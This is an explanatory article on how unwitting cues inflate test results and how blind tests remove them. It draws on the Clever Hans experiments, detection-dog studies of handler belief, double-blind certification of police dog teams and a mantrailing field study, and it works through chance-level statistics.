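# Blind tests for unwitting cues: detection dogs, facilitated communication and AI evaluation

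## Unwitting cues and what a blind test removes

In 1904, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans appeared to read, spell and do arithmetic. His owner Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, had spent four years teaching him with wooden pins, a counting frame and a chart of letters. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping with his right forefoot. He had learned to watch people, and could neither read nor count. Without knowing it, whoever asked a question leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, then moved their head a fraction when Hans reached the right number of taps, and he stopped.

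The horse's name now stands for a general problem in testing. A cue is any signal that gives the subject of a test information about the expected answer, whether or not the sender intends it. People who know an answer can give cues without noticing. The problem arises between a detection dog and its handler (the person who works the dog, reads its behaviour and declares an alert), and between a disabled person who spells out messages and the facilitator who supports that person's hand or arm, or holds the letterboard. Similar problems arise in testing AI systems, where the wording of a question or the contents of a file can reveal the answer. The standard remedy is a blind test, which keeps the answer from the people who might pass it on.

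### Clever Hans under test

In September 1904 a group of thirteen men, among them a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, looked for a trick. One man watched von Osten's head, another his eyes and others his hands, and they found nothing. In a statement, they ruled out deliberate signals and also unintentional signals of any familiar kind, and many people took this to mean that Hans could think. Stumpf then began an experimental study and had Oskar Pfungst, a co-worker at his institute, run the experiments. Pfungst's report came out in German in 1907 and in English, as *Clever Hans*, in 1911.

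The group had looked for the signal and missed it. Pfungst instead began by varying what the questioner knew. He held up number cards so that only the horse could see them, and asked Hans to tap the number. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. In another task, Hans had to pick out a named word from a row of placards without the questioner knowing where it hung. Pfungst alternated these trials with ones in which the questioner knew the answer.

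| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% correct (42 trials) | 8% correct (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word | 100% correct (14 trials) | 0% correct (12 trials) |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 correct | 3 of 31 correct |

The alternation matters as much as the percentages. Von Osten was quick to say that Hans was tired or out of sorts, which could have explained a long run of failures but not failures that came within moments of successes. In one series where von Osten asked the questions, Hans tapped 14 for a card that showed 8, then tapped 8 once von Osten had seen the card. For a card that showed 10, he tapped 17 at first and 10 after von Osten had seen it.

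Hans needed something from the people around him, and Pfungst tested whhe was getting it by sight. He fitted the horse with large blinders and stood within earshot, sometimes in view and sometimes not. Hans was right in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, but in only two of the 35 (6%) in which he certainly could not. In another 11 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen the questioner. Since Hans did well with the blinders on when the questioner was in view, the discomfort of wearing them does not explain the failures.

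An earlier set of blinders had been too small, and its results show how an incomplete control can mislead. Hans strained to see around the edge, and in 39 of 108 trials it was doubtful whether he could see the questioner. He answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted them as trials in which the horse could not see, which made Hans appear to be right about half the time without seeing anyone. A newspaper then reported that he could still answer in blinders.

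Pfungst watched von Osten closely and eventually saw what the group of thirteen had missed. After asking a question, von Osten bent his head and trunk slightly forward, and Hans began to tap. When Hans reached the expected number, von Osten jerked his head slightly upward, and Hans drew his foot back. Pfungst later estimated the jerk at no more than a fifth of a millimetre. Stopwatch measurements generally put the head movement before the horse's reaction, though von Osten's timings were messy because his movement was so hard to see. Pfungst settled the matter by controlling the taps himself. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent forward until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 and did not move until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14.

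He had been making the same movements himself for days without knowing it. He admits in a footnote that even after discovering this, he found them as hard to suppress as when he was working with the horse. In the laboratory he took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people stood beside him and thought of numbers. All but two of them made the same kind of movement. Hardly any felt themselves move, and none worked out what he was looking at.

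### From what someone knows to a false result

The mechanism does not depend on horses. Its general form has four steps:

1. Someone knows the right answer, or expects a particular one.
2. A signal escapes, by posture, voice, touch, timing or some other route.
3. The subject acts on the signal, or the person interpreting the subject's behaviour lets the expectation decide what the behaviour meant.
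4. The result goes on record as evidence of the subject's ability.

A questioner's expectation can cue the animal just as knowledge can, even when the expected answer is wrong. When Pfungst asked Hans how many angles a hexagon has, the horse answered 6, then 2, then 27, matching the number Pfungst was thinking of each time. According to the newspapers, a bystander once pointed out that Hans had given the wrong day of the week. Von Osten agreed that it was Friday, not Thursday, and when he asked again, Hans answered correctly.

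An interpreter is needed because many subjects do not give an answer that anyone could simply write down. Hoof taps are easy to count, but when a dog sniffing along a row of suitcases slows down, turns back and perhaps sits, somebody has to decide whether that was an alert. *Crime Scene/Death Investigation* (2017), the AAFS Standards Board's glossary of terms used by American dog teams, defines an alert as a change in behaviour "as interpreted by the canine handler". A handler who expects drugs in the third suitcase could therefore produce a false result without sending the dog any signal, so experiments with working teams have had to deal with handlers misreading the dog as well as cueing it. In supported typing, the signal may be a movement of the facilitator's own hand that the facilitator does not feel as their own.

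In a blind test, nobody present knows the answer, so nobody can signal it, even unwittingly, or let knowledge of it shape how they interpret the subject's behaviour. People can still have expectations and steer the subject towards a guess, but their guesses are unrelated to the right answer, so over enough trials they cannot raise the score.

Blinders act at a later step, by blocking one route that a signal might take, so the investigator has to know the route or try them all. Stumpf admitted afterwards that he had expected some sort of faint nasal whisper, not movements. If the blinders had made no difference, Pfungst was ready to go on to test hearing, smell, touch and even an unknown sense. The number cards made this search unnecessary for the main question, because they showed that Hans could not read numbers even though nobody yet knew how he was getting them right.

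This holds only if no one present knows the answer. In one test of Hans's supposed knowledge of the calendar, the questioner had not worked out the answers, and Hans got 4 of 14 dates right, more than he should have. The horse's keeper was standing nearby and had worked out those four himself. When the questions moved on to more distant dates, neither the keeper nor the horse could answer. In another case, Carl Schillings, a zoologist and traveller who often exhibited Hans, asked the horse to tap numbers that only a companion had in mind, and was astonished when the answers were correct. Schillings had started the tapping by leaning forward and the companion had stopped it by moving his head, so it took both men to produce the answer.

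### Scoring a blind test

Those two episodes are the reason to distinguish single-blind from double-blind tests. In a single-blind test, the evaluator knows the outcome and the handler does not, according to *Single-Blind Assessment/Testing*, an entry in the forensic lexicon of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Schillings's test was single-blind in this sense, with the companion as evaluator. NIST's *Double-Blind Assessment* requires that neither the assessor nor the handler know where the target is, or whether there is one. That definition doesn't cover the keeper, who was neither questioner nor evaluator. In a strict double-blind test, nobody present who could influence the result knows the right answer.

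Suppose a dog team has to say which of four closed boxes contains a target scent. If the handler knows the right box, the team can score 20 out of 20 even if the dog has no sense of smell. In a single-blind test, the handler does not know the right box but the evaluator does. The evaluator may stop writing or hold his breath when the dog reaches it. In a double-blind test, a third person draws lots to choose the box, hides the scent, and leaves before the team and the evaluator come in. At the end, that person checks the team's answers against the list of correct boxes.

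The score on a blind test has to be compared with the chance level, which is the success rate that guessing alone would produce, here one in four. Over 20 rounds, a guessing team gets five right on average and nine or more right about 4% of the time, so eight or nine correct answers are weak evidence that the dog can smell the target, and fifteen are very strong evidence. The chance level was harder to calculate for Hans, because he could tap almost any number but favoured some, especially 3. In a blind test of musical notes, he got one answer right out of 20, and that answer was 3.

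An alert at the box containing the scent is a hit, and an alert at an empty box is a false alert. Any report of results has to include both, because a dog that alerts at all four boxes never misses a target. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* (Lazarowski, Krichbaum and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual definitions. The hit rate is the number of hits divided by the number of targets the dog encountered, and the false-alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of opportunities to make one. When a team may alert as often as it likes, chance performance means alerting at full and empty boxes at the same rate, and the 25% figure no longer applies.

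In the four-box test, the handler still knows that there is exactly one target, so if the dog passes three boxes without reacting, the handler knows the scent must be in the fourth. Dogs seem to learn this rule too. Lazarowski and colleagues describe a common tendency to give a false alert at the last position in a row. The solution is to include some blank searches, rounds in which all four boxes are empty and any alert is false, without telling anyone which rounds they are. Blank searches are also about the only way to catch a team that always reports a find. In real police work, an alert that turns up nothing proves little, because the dog may have smelled a trace of something no longer there. NIST's *Non-Productive Response* acknowledges that nobody can tell this apart from an error in the field.

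### Honest people and failed tests

The evidence indicates that von Osten was not a fraud, although many of Hans's critics called him one. He charged no admission, he agreed to whatever precautions the September group wanted to take, and Hans often failed in front of a large audience, when a trickster would most have wanted a success. But honesty rules out only deliberate signals, so von Osten's honesty cannot settle whether a cue was present. Pfungst was honest too, and so were the officers and scientists who got correct answers from the horse while von Osten was away.

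Experience, if anything, makes a questioner's unwitting cues more effective and harder to detect. Pfungst got a correct 7 from Hans in 53% of attempts in the first half of his own trials and 96% in the second half. He attributed the improvement to his own practice, which had made him better at giving cues while he was still testing whether there were any. Von Osten, who had years of practice, got about 90% right throughout, with the smallest movements of anyone who worked regularly with the horse.

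Von Osten believed that Hans could hear questions he spoke only inwardly, and he tested the idea by muffling the horse's ears or deflecting the sound with a placard. Hans answered wrongly in 95% of the 20 trials with his hearing supposedly blocked and in none of the 28 trials with it open. But von Osten knew before each trial what ought to happen, and his theory was false. When Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave correct answers with his ears muffled, and also when Pfungst had not asked any question, even inwardly.

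Failing a blind test does not prove that a subject has no ability. Hans failed at arithmetic but had a remarkable talent for seeing movements that a circus manager missed. A subject may also fail because the test conditions upset it, or because there were too few trials to reveal a modest ability. Or it may have come to rely so heavily on cues that it looks for them instead of attempting the task, as Hans did when he tore at his lines to see the questioner. When a dog and handler are tested together, either may be responsible for a failure. Lazarowski and colleagues point out that a handler who hurries a dog through a search may cause it to miss a target that it never had the chance to smell.

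Pfungst concluded that Hans could not count or read, and he had more evidence for this than the blind trials alone. In the same courtyard, minutes apart, Hans succeeded whenever the questioner knew the answer, so neither nerves nor the setting explains his failures. The known movements explained his successes, and Pfungst could get any number he wanted from Hans by making them. Pfungst still limited his conclusion to Hans. He wrote that Hans had lived a confined and unnatural life and that other methods might bring out more in a horse, although he doubted that they would bring out thought.

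## Experiments on whether a handler's belief changes what a dog reports

A handler who expects to find drugs can cue the dog to alert falsely, or can mistake a long sniff or a turn of the head for an alert. The record shows the same false alert in both cases, but the remedies differ. Having the handler look away may reduce cueing, but misreading will continue unless someone who doesn't share the handler's expectation judges the dog.

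*Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) lists cues that Papet saw handlers give while training and testing teams for homeland security work. Handlers changed the pitch of their voice, tightened the leash, circled back to a place the dog had already sniffed, reached for the reward too soon or stood still near a possible target. The article also describes an experiment in which dogs smelled fragments of a car bomb and then followed a person's trail. Two dogs alerted to the wrong person, and the researchers concluded from the video that the handlers had cued them. According to Lazarowski and colleagues, dogs will often follow a human cue even when it contradicts what they can perceive.

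Handlers can misread a dog because its response is often unclear. In *Insights from the field* (2026), handlers said they have to make judgement calls based on what they know of their own dog. In a KCUR radio report (2017), a man named Helfers recalled new teams failing a test in which several cars in a row held no drugs. He said the handlers kept working the dog around a car after it had found nothing, and "maybe they seen something that wasn't there". Handlers can also miss a correct find. K9 Nose Work Blog's *Is Your K9 Nose Work Dog Working You* (2014) describes a class in which the instructor told a handler which of ten boxes held the scent. The handler lost her bearings and thought it was a different box. Her dog sniffed hard at the right one and pushed it across the floor, but she rewarded him only when the instructor told her to.

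Afterwards it can be very hard to tell whether a handler cued a dog or misread it. Ensminger and Papet recount a federal case in Nebraska, decided in 2000, in which a state trooper testified that his dog had alerted to a car by sniffing more intensely. He conceded that perhaps only someone who knew the dog would notice the change. The dog had not scratched at the car, as it was trained to do when it located the source of a smell. Defence experts who watched the video thought the trooper could have caused the behaviour himself by stopping, blocking the dog's way or switching the leash between hands. The trooper may have cued the dog, misread it, or done both within a few seconds, and the court threw out the evidence.

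### False markers in a church

The best-known experiment on this question is *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011), from the University of California, Davis. Lisa Lit, the lead author, had been a detection-dog handler herself. The study tested 18 teams from law-enforcement agencies, all certified to detect drugs, explosives or both. The dogs had between two and seven years' experience, and some of the handlers had far more. The teams searched a church that none of them had visited and that was unlikely ever to have held drugs or explosives.

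The experimenters told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three of their target scents, and that in two of the rooms a piece of red paper would show where a target was. In fact, no room contained a target. To keep up the pretence, an experimenter began each day by carrying a box of marijuana samples and a bag of gunpowder samples into the rooms and setting them down briefly by the door.

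The experimenters used the paper to influence the handlers, and hid decoys (sausages and tennis balls) in two of the rooms to influence the dogs. One room had only the paper, one had only decoys, one had paper where the decoys were hidden, and one had neither. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes at a time, in an order that varied from team to team (UC Davis Health, 2011). An observer who did not know how the room had been set up recorded each place where the handler declared an alert.

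The handlers declared 225 alerts in 144 searches, and every alert was false. Only 21 searches (15%) ended without an alert. One team appears to have made no alerts at all, which would account for eight of those 21. The other 17 teams would then have completed only 13 of their 136 searches (just under 10%) without an alert.

The number of alerts did not differ significantly between the four conditions, though clean searches were more common in the rooms without paper. What changed was the location of the alerts. The trade site AviationPros gives these counts:

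| Condition (36 searches each) | Alerts at the paper or decoy |
|---|---|
| Untouched room | none to count |
| Paper only | 32 |
| Decoys only | 17 |
| Paper at the decoys | 30 |

The figures in AviationPros make sense as alerts at the marked or baited spot. They cannot be alerts in the whole room, as AviationPros presents them, because that would leave 146 of the 225 alerts for the untouched room, when the totals were about the same in every room. If so, handlers declared an alert at the paper in almost nine out of ten searches where there was paper alone, and adding food and toys did not raise the number. If the dogs' own curiosity had caused most of the alerts, a hidden sausage should have drawn more of them than a sheet of paper.

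### How far the church results go

Lit and colleagues also write that the number of alerts "confirms that handler beliefs affect performance" (reproduced in Drug Policy Facts' *Drug Detection Dogs*). The number is much weaker evidence for this than the clustering of alerts at the paper. The same teams searched rooms with and without the paper, but no group of handlers searched the same rooms believing them to be empty. The handlers had reason to expect targets in every room, including the untouched one, so there is no way to tell how many of the 225 alerts would have happened anyway.

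Ensminger and Papet suspect that some of the dogs may have smelled something real. The bag held about 170 grams of gunpowder, while many trainers use between one and ten grams, and some smell could have remained after the experimenter removed it. Lit and colleagues had already argued against this, saying that no dog alerted by the doors where the containers had stood and that detection dogs learn to find a source and ignore scattered traces. Ensminger and Papet dispute the second point because trainers routinely teach dogs to follow scattered traces to their source. They also note that some dogs alerted to a first-aid kit, which may have contained a chemical that cocaine dogs recognise. Testing the dogs in a few rooms where the samples had never been would have settled the matter. Some handlers thought instead that dogs were alerting where earlier dogs had left saliva.

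These are fair objections to the total, but they explain the pattern much less well, since neither gunpowder in the air nor saliva on the furniture is likely to collect around pieces of red paper.

A more serious limit is that the experiment had no targets, so it could not measure hits. A handler who trusts a marker might declare more alerts there whether or not a target is present, in which case a correct marker would help the team as much as a false one hurts it. Or the marker might draw the team away from a real target on the other side of the room. The church results fit both possibilities. They also don't give a false-alert rate for ordinary work, although AviationPros took them to suggest one of up to 45–50%. Lit herself said the findings did not call the teams' abilities into question.

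The experiment also doesn't show whether the handlers cued their dogs or misread them. The observers recorded what the handlers declared, but nobody scored what the dogs did. The searches were not filmed, a decision that Ensminger and Papet call "curious". Lit compared the result with Clever Hans, which suggests cueing, and she may be right. The dogs were trained to respond by sitting, lying down or barking, and an honest handler seems unlikely to imagine a bark. But a handler who believes that the target is there may not wait for the full response. Some may have assumed that the paper marked the target and that a dog which failed to react had missed it. Lit wanted someone to repeat the experiment with cameras to find out what the handlers were doing.

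### Telling handlers how many targets to expect

Nine years later, DeChant, Ford and Hall (2020), from Texas Tech University and a Las Vegas dog-training company, did use cameras, but with a milder intervention. For *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior*, they recruited 20 professional teams and 39 sport teams. The professionals' dogs searched for explosives, drugs, bed bugs or fire accelerants, depending on their training. The sport teams, which compete at finding scents as a hobby, searched for birch oil.

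Each team searched three areas with no time limit. The first and second areas each held one target. The third held none, and its only distraction was a pair of plastic gloves. Half of the handlers learned beforehand that there were exactly two targets and that one area was empty. The others heard only that they would search three areas. Whenever a handler declared an alert, the experimenter immediately said whether it was correct.

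In the sport teams, handlers who did not know the number of targets spent 69 seconds longer in the empty area than those who did, and their dogs looked back at them about three times as often. These dogs did not give more false alerts, even though a dog that looks at its handler is well placed to receive a cue. The professional teams showed no significant difference in search time, looks back or false alerts.

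In the empty area, 40% of the professional teams and 51% of the sport teams declared at least one false alert. This casts some doubt on how many of the false alerts in the church were due to what the handlers had been led to believe, though the teams and rooms were different. Eight sport handlers knew there were two targets and had already found both, but two of the eight still declared an alert in the empty area.

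Some of these errors may have started with the dog. Among the sport teams, false alerts in the first two areas came about 20 seconds later in the search than hits. DeChant and colleagues suggest that a dog that hasn't found anything for a while may alert in the hope of a reward.

The video also showed that when a team missed a target, the dog had still sniffed at it longer than at a similar spot three metres away, by about 3 seconds in the sport teams and 9.5 seconds in the professional ones. So a dog can show interest in a target without giving a clear alert, and the handler's expectations may affect whether they call a find or walk on. DeChant and colleagues warn that extra sniffing could also lead to false alerts if the handler's bias is strong enough, but they did not test this.

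The lack of a difference in false alerts should be interpreted cautiously. In a survey afterwards, handlers who knew the number of targets were no less likely to say that they had expected one in the third area. They may have misremembered, suspected a trick, or not wanted to admit that the information had swayed them. The briefing may also have failed to change what they believed.

The missed targets made this worse. Half of the professional teams missed the target in the first area, and about half of the sport teams missed the one in the second. A handler who knew there were two targets and had found only one could reasonably think the other was still to come, so for some teams the briefing would have raised the expectation of a target when it was supposed to lower it. DeChant and colleagues still found no difference in false alerts when they looked only at sport teams that had found both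 targets, but there were only 18 such teams.

The full groups were small too. The sport groups had about 20 teams each. With a false-alert rate of around half, their rates would have to differ by roughly 30 percentage points to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect of 10 or 15 points. The professional groups had only ten teams each.

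### A judge who faced the wall

DeChant and colleagues ran a second experiment on the same day to test whether a judge who knows the answer unwittingly reveals it. Fourteen of the professional teams and all 39 sport teams did two more searches, each with one target. The judge watched one search and faced a wall during the other, which the researchers called double-blind. Accuracy was statistically similar in the two conditions for both kinds of team.

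The test was not strictly double-blind, because the judge knew where the target was both times and the handlers knew that she knew. Facing the wall stopped her from seeing the dog, so she could not react to seeing it approach the right place, but this blocked only one kind of signal, as the blinders on Hans did.

The judge was also a researcher who knew about unwitting cues and was trying not to give any. DeChant and colleagues point this out, and recall that Pfungst had trouble suppressing his own movements. They conclude that an impartial judge can be present without helping the team, but that a judge who badly wants the dog to succeed might still give cues. The first conclusion is slightly too strong, since each team did only one search in each condition. The experiment gives some reassurance about one careful judge, but it is little guide to what would happen if the judge were the handler's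 colleague and hoped the team would pass.

### A false location and a true number

The lack of an effect in DeChant's experiment does little to undermine the clustering in Lit's, because the two studies gave handlers very different things to believe. Lit's experimenter told handlers that a target was at a particular spot, which gave them somewhere to slow down, look hard and expect a response. DeChant's handlers heard only how many targets there were, or heard nothing, so they had no reason to stop at one spot rather than another. Knowing the number may well affect how long handlers keep looking, as it did in the sport teams.

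Police work includes both situations and many in between. Ensminger and Papet compare the church experiment to officers watching a suspect drive off with a pound of marijuana and later leave the car without it. The handler who brings the dog has in effect been told that the drugs are there. More often, an officer finds a driver's behaviour suspicious and has a hunch. DeChant and colleagues argue that not knowing is the more realistic condition to study. But neither study tested anything like a hunch, which is usually about a particular car and so is more specific than a number, but weaker than a sheet of paper that an experimenter has vouched for.

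There is one contrary report, K9 Nose Work Blog's summary of a test posted on Roger Abrantes's blog in 2012. Unlike Lit's test, this one included real target scents, and the dogs found them whatever their handlers believed. False alerts increased with handlers' beliefs, as in Lit's test, but the increase was not statistically significant. The summary gives no numbers, so it is unclear whether the effect was absent or the test was too small to detect it.

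### Work since 2020

DeChant and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody had followed up Lit's experiment, and no direct replication seems to have appeared between 2021 and 2026. The finding is well known, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from one experiment with 18 teams and no video.

More recent field work includes at least one clear case of a handler steering a dog. *Feasibility study on using a detection dog to localize hibernacula* (2026) describes a dog trained to find the places where adders spend the winter. At one of two sites where radio tracking had located a snake, the dog indicated the correct place in a search meant to be double-blind. A table of results would have counted this alert as a success, but the researchers concluded that the handler, who knew the area from earlier surveys, had unintentionally directed the dog there. They accepted only the other find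 as independent, because neither the handler nor the assistants had prior information about that site.

Other researchers have built tests that deal with cueing and misreading separately. Mallikarjun, Swartz and colleagues (2023), in *Canine detection of chronic wasting disease (CWD) in laboratory and field settings*, trained three dogs to recognise the droppings of deer with a fatal brain disease. In the laboratory, the dogs searched a wheel of samples out of sight of their handlers, who did not know which sample was positive. The researchers who did know watched from another room. The team also measured how long each dog spent at each sample, which gives a record that does not depend on a handler's opinion. A similar record from the church would have shown whether the dogs sat down beside the red paper.

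*Investigation of the Impact of Extraneous Odours on the Detection Capability* (2026), a study of explosives dogs, went further by having someone other than the handler judge whether the dog had alerted. Neither the handler nor the operator in charge knew which box held the target. The handler sent the dog to search, then turned their back. The operator watched on video and entered the number of the box where the dog alerted, and software turned on a green or red light to show whether the answer was correct. The handler could still make a sound, but it could not reveal where the target was because the handler didn't know. Neither of these studies gave handlers a false belief, so they cannot show what Lit's handlers were doing when they reached the paper markers.

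## Double-blind tests for certifying dogs, and what they found

In most American states, an alert by a certified drug dog gives the police the right to search a car. Teams must renew their certificates periodically, usually with a regional association of police dog handlers, and some associations set harder tests than others. In a traditional test, the officials know where every target is and tell the handler how many there are. David Latimer, a trainer who founded the World Detector Dog Organization, described in Pest Management Professional how such officials might give the answer away. They might stand in a doorway until the team has found the target, but keep the doorway clear if the room has no target. They might gasp when the dog comes near the right spot, or sigh with relief when it leaves an empty corner without alerting. Because nobody picks the hiding places at random, a handler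 who takes the test repeatedly may also learn where the officials tend to put targets.

### A layout decided by dice

Fred Helfers, the trainer who recalled new teams failing a row of drug-free cars, designed a different test for the Pacific Northwest Police Detection Dog Association. Kaste (2017), in *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs*, watched it for NPR, the American public radio network. It goes like this:

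1. Before the test, Helfers spends hours rolling dice to decide which suitcases or cars will hold drugs. Sometimes the dice leave a search area empty, and this can happen several times in a row.
2. On the day, another roll of a die sends the team to a particular room or group of cars.
3. The handler takes the dog in, searches and comes out. The official running the test in the room doesn't know the layout either.
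4. Helfers, who does know it, watches from outside through a partly masked window.

Someone compares the handler's calls with the layout only after the handler has made them.

With dice, a handler has no pattern to guess and doesn't know how many targets there are, so finding one is no reason to stop looking. The empty areas also make the test more like real work. In *Insights from the field*, one bomb-dog handler describes searching some 500 cars, none of which held a target.

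It can be hard to know when to reward the dog in a double-blind test. Lazarowski and colleagues report that working teams often prefer single-blind tests because an observer can tell the handler at once whether an alert was right. When a reader of Latimer's column asked how a handler in a double-blind test can avoid rewarding a false alert, Latimer replied that handlers should already be skipping some rewards in training, so that a missing one doesn't bother the dog. The green and red lights in the explosives-dog study described earlier are another solution. But immediate feedback reveals part of the layout. If an area can hold only one target, a handler who hears that the first alert was correct knows that the area holds no others.

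The method is still practical despite these difficulties. Helfers has run such tests for about 15 years and gives other trainers a 12-page protocol, according to a class announcement for a police-dog conference, HITS's *Conducting Double Blind Exercises for K9 Team Certifications and the ORT process* (2026).

A test also needs enough targets. Dunham (2019) calculates a minimum in a presentation on certification. If a certificate means that a team misses no more than 5% of targets, a test with ten targets cannot allow any misses, because one miss is 10%. Allowing one miss requires at least 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 targets. Dunham adds 20 empty boxes, for a total of 40, with a new random layout for every run.

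Even with 20 targets, the result depends a lot on luck. A team that misses one target in ten on average will find at least 19 out of 20 about 39% of the time.

### What the American standard requires

The AAFS Standards Board's *Standard for Training and Certification of Canine Detection of Explosives* (ANSI/ASB Standard 092, 2021) sets out how American bomb-dog teams should train and qualify. NIST takes its definition of a double-blind test from this standard, and that definition covers only the assessor and the handler. Under the standard's instructions for running such a test, however, nobody present with the team may know the right outcome of any part of it, including whether an area is blank.

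The standard recommends that at least one part of a certification "should" be double-blind and requires any part that isn't to be single-blind, so a team can qualify without taking a double-blind test. Fifteen years earlier, SWGDOG's *Scientific Working Group on Dogs and Orthogonal Detection Guidelines* (2006) listed a double-blind assessment as one of three types of test, of which a certification had to include two.

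Standard 092 requires that the handler not know the number of targets, but one of its rules can reveal it. A luggage test needs at least ten bags and at least two targets, with no more than one target for every five bags, so a test with ten bags must have exactly two targets. A handler who has read the standard can work this out by counting the bags, and can stop looking after the second find. Helfers's dice avoid this problem because any number of bags can end up with drugs, including none.

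To pass, a team must find at least 90% of the targets and give false alerts at no more than 10% of the opportunities. When a row of bags holds only two targets, a team that misses one has found 50% and fails that part of the test. This standard is strict, but it is a crude measure of ability because a single lapse can produce the same score as a serious weakness.

Few teams have met this standard so far. In the survey for *Insights from the field*, 44% of bomb-dog handlers who answered the question had never heard of the standard, and 14% said their dog was certified under it.

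### Certification with and without the answer in the room

The best evidence on how much blinding matters in certification comes from Quigley-McBride, Prada-Tiedemann and Helfers (2026), in *Strengthening operational performance in canine detection teams with double-blind certification testing*. They analysed six years of annual tests for drug dogs, from 2012 to 2017. The records covered 133 teams, which made 667 first attempts and 132 second attempts. These are the pass rates:

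| Search | Single-blind | Double-blind |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 94% | 72% |
| Luggage | 100% | 88% |

For vehicles, the failure rate rose from 6% to 28%. Many teams appear in the figures several times, with about five first attempts each on average, so the records are weaker evidence than results from 667 separate teams would be. Still, a gap of 22 percentage points is too large to attribute to a few unlucky teams. Helfers has long promoted double-blind tests and so has an interest in the result, but pass and fail records leave less room for interpretation than an observer's impressions would.

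In the double-blind trials, the evaluator no longer knew where the targets were, and neither the evaluator nor the handler knew how many there were, so the drop may not be due entirely to the evaluators having cued the teams before.

Hiding the number of targets from the handler can lower the pass rate even if nobody gives any cues. Suppose a dog alerts at a hidden target nine times out of ten and at an empty car one time in fifty. The team has to search ten cars, one of which holds drugs, and passes if it calls that car and no other. A handler who knows there is one target can stop at the first alert, and can repeat the search once if the dog doesn't alert at any car. This team will pass about 89% of the time. A handler who doesn't know the number has to let the dog check every car and call every alert. With the same dog, that handler will pass only about 75% of the time.

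So the drop could be mostly a matter of cues from the evaluator, mostly a matter of the missing number, or a mixture. Facing the wall made no measurable difference to accuracy in the experiment by DeChant and colleagues, which is a slight reason to suspect the number. A test with three conditions could separate the two explanations:

- The evaluator knows the layout and the handler knows the number.
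- The evaluator knows the layout but the handler doesn't know the number.
- Nobody present knows either.

Comparing the first and second conditions would show the effect of the number, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the evaluator's knowledge.

In a roadside search, nobody tells the handler how many packets of drugs are in the car or where they are. If a team needs either piece of information to pass a certification test, its certificate overstates what it can do at work. A judge deciding whether to trust the certificate therefore has less need to know which of the two helped the team pass.

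### What a second attempt can show

Many of the teams that failed a double-blind trial passed on their second attempt. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that at least some of the shortfall may be easy to fix with practice. This is plausible because a handler who has always known the number of targets may need to learn when to move on from an empty car. The second attempts are also evidence against the idea that these teams could find drugs only by reading an evaluator, since the evaluator still didn't know where the drugs were.

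But luck would produce the same pattern. If every team had a 72% chance of passing any vehicle search, 72% of the teams that failed would pass the next time without having learned anything, and 92% of all teams would have passed after two attempts. An association that allows an immediate retry can therefore issue almost as many certificates as it did with single-blind tests. Under the stricter Standard 092, a team that fails must complete a documented plan to correct whatever went wrong before it can try again.

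Retesting the teams that passed would help show whether they passed because of practice or luck. If it was mostly luck, many of them would fail the second time. In a study of a different kind of dog, the successful teams took such a retest and could not repeat their success.

### Seventy mantrailing teams

A mantrailing dog smells something that a person has worn or handled, then must follow that person's trail and ignore everyone else's. Police forces use these dogs widely, and courts have repeatedly had to decide how much weight to give their results as evidence. Volmary (2026), in *Initial trail selection in mantrailing dogs under double-blind field conditions*, tested 70 teams on two disused military sites.

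The first task used a crossroads with four possible routes. One person drew a route and walked it, and about 15 to 30 minutes later the dog had to set off in the right direction. A dog that guessed would be right 25% of the time. The dogs chose correctly in 28% of 72 tests.

In the second task, four people the dog did not know set out from the crossroads at the same time, each in a different direction. Each had supplied a sock worn for about a day, and a fifth sock came from someone who had not walked there. The five socks were in identical jars, and the handler drew one. The dog had to follow the matching trail or, if the sock belonged to the absent person, not set off after anyone. The study's coordinator walked with the team but did not know whose sock had been drawn or who had gone which way.

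The chance level here is 20%, however willing the dog is to set off. The right person's trail is there in four draws out of five, and a dog that always chooses a trail at random has a one-in-four chance of picking it, so it is right one time in five overall. A dog that never sets off is right only when the handler draws the absent person's sock, which is also one draw in five.

The dogs were right in 17 of 94 trials, or 18%. To see whether that differs from guessing, treat each trial as an independent guess with a 20% chance of success. The probability of exactly *k* correct answers is then

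P(*k*) = C(94, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(94 − *k*)

where C(94, *k*) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 94 trials are the correct ones. On average, guessing gives 94 × 0.2 = 18.8 correct answers. Adding up the probabilities from 17 to 94 shows that guessing dogs would do at least this well about 72% of the time. The dogs would have needed 26 correct answers for guessing to reach their score less than 5% of the time.

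This does not prove that the dogs had no ability. If their true success rate had been 25%, they would have reached 26 correct answers only about a third of the time, so the test could easily have missed an ability that small. Dogs with a 40% success rate would almost certainly have reached 26, but they would still have been wrong more often than right, making their choices poor evidence that a suspect was at a crime scene.

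The calculation is slightly oversimplified because some of the 94 trials were retests of the same dogs. The first round avoids this problem because each of the 70 teams had only one trial. In that round, 14 teams were right, or exactly 20%.

Volmary then invited back the 14 teams that had been right and six whose dogs had shown some interest in the correct trail without settling on it. If the first round had picked out the dogs with real ability, these 20 teams should have done much better than chance. Only three were right, when guessing would give four on average. Five teams came back for a third round, and none was right. That round is too small to mean much, since five guessing teams would all fail about a third of the time. The second round is stronger evidence, because if those 20 teams had been able to choose correctly even half the time, three or fewer would have been right only about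 once in 800 repetitions.

### How far the mantrailing result goes

Some of the 70 teams did operational work, while others trained for sport or recreation. About 60% had passed all or part of a mantrailing examination, and experience ranged from less than a year to more than eight years. A police force may have better dogs than this average. Volmary found no sign that certified or more experienced teams did better, but splitting 70 teams into smaller groups leaves little power to detect a difference. The results are therefore stronger evidence about how this group practised mantrailing than about the best dogs in the field.

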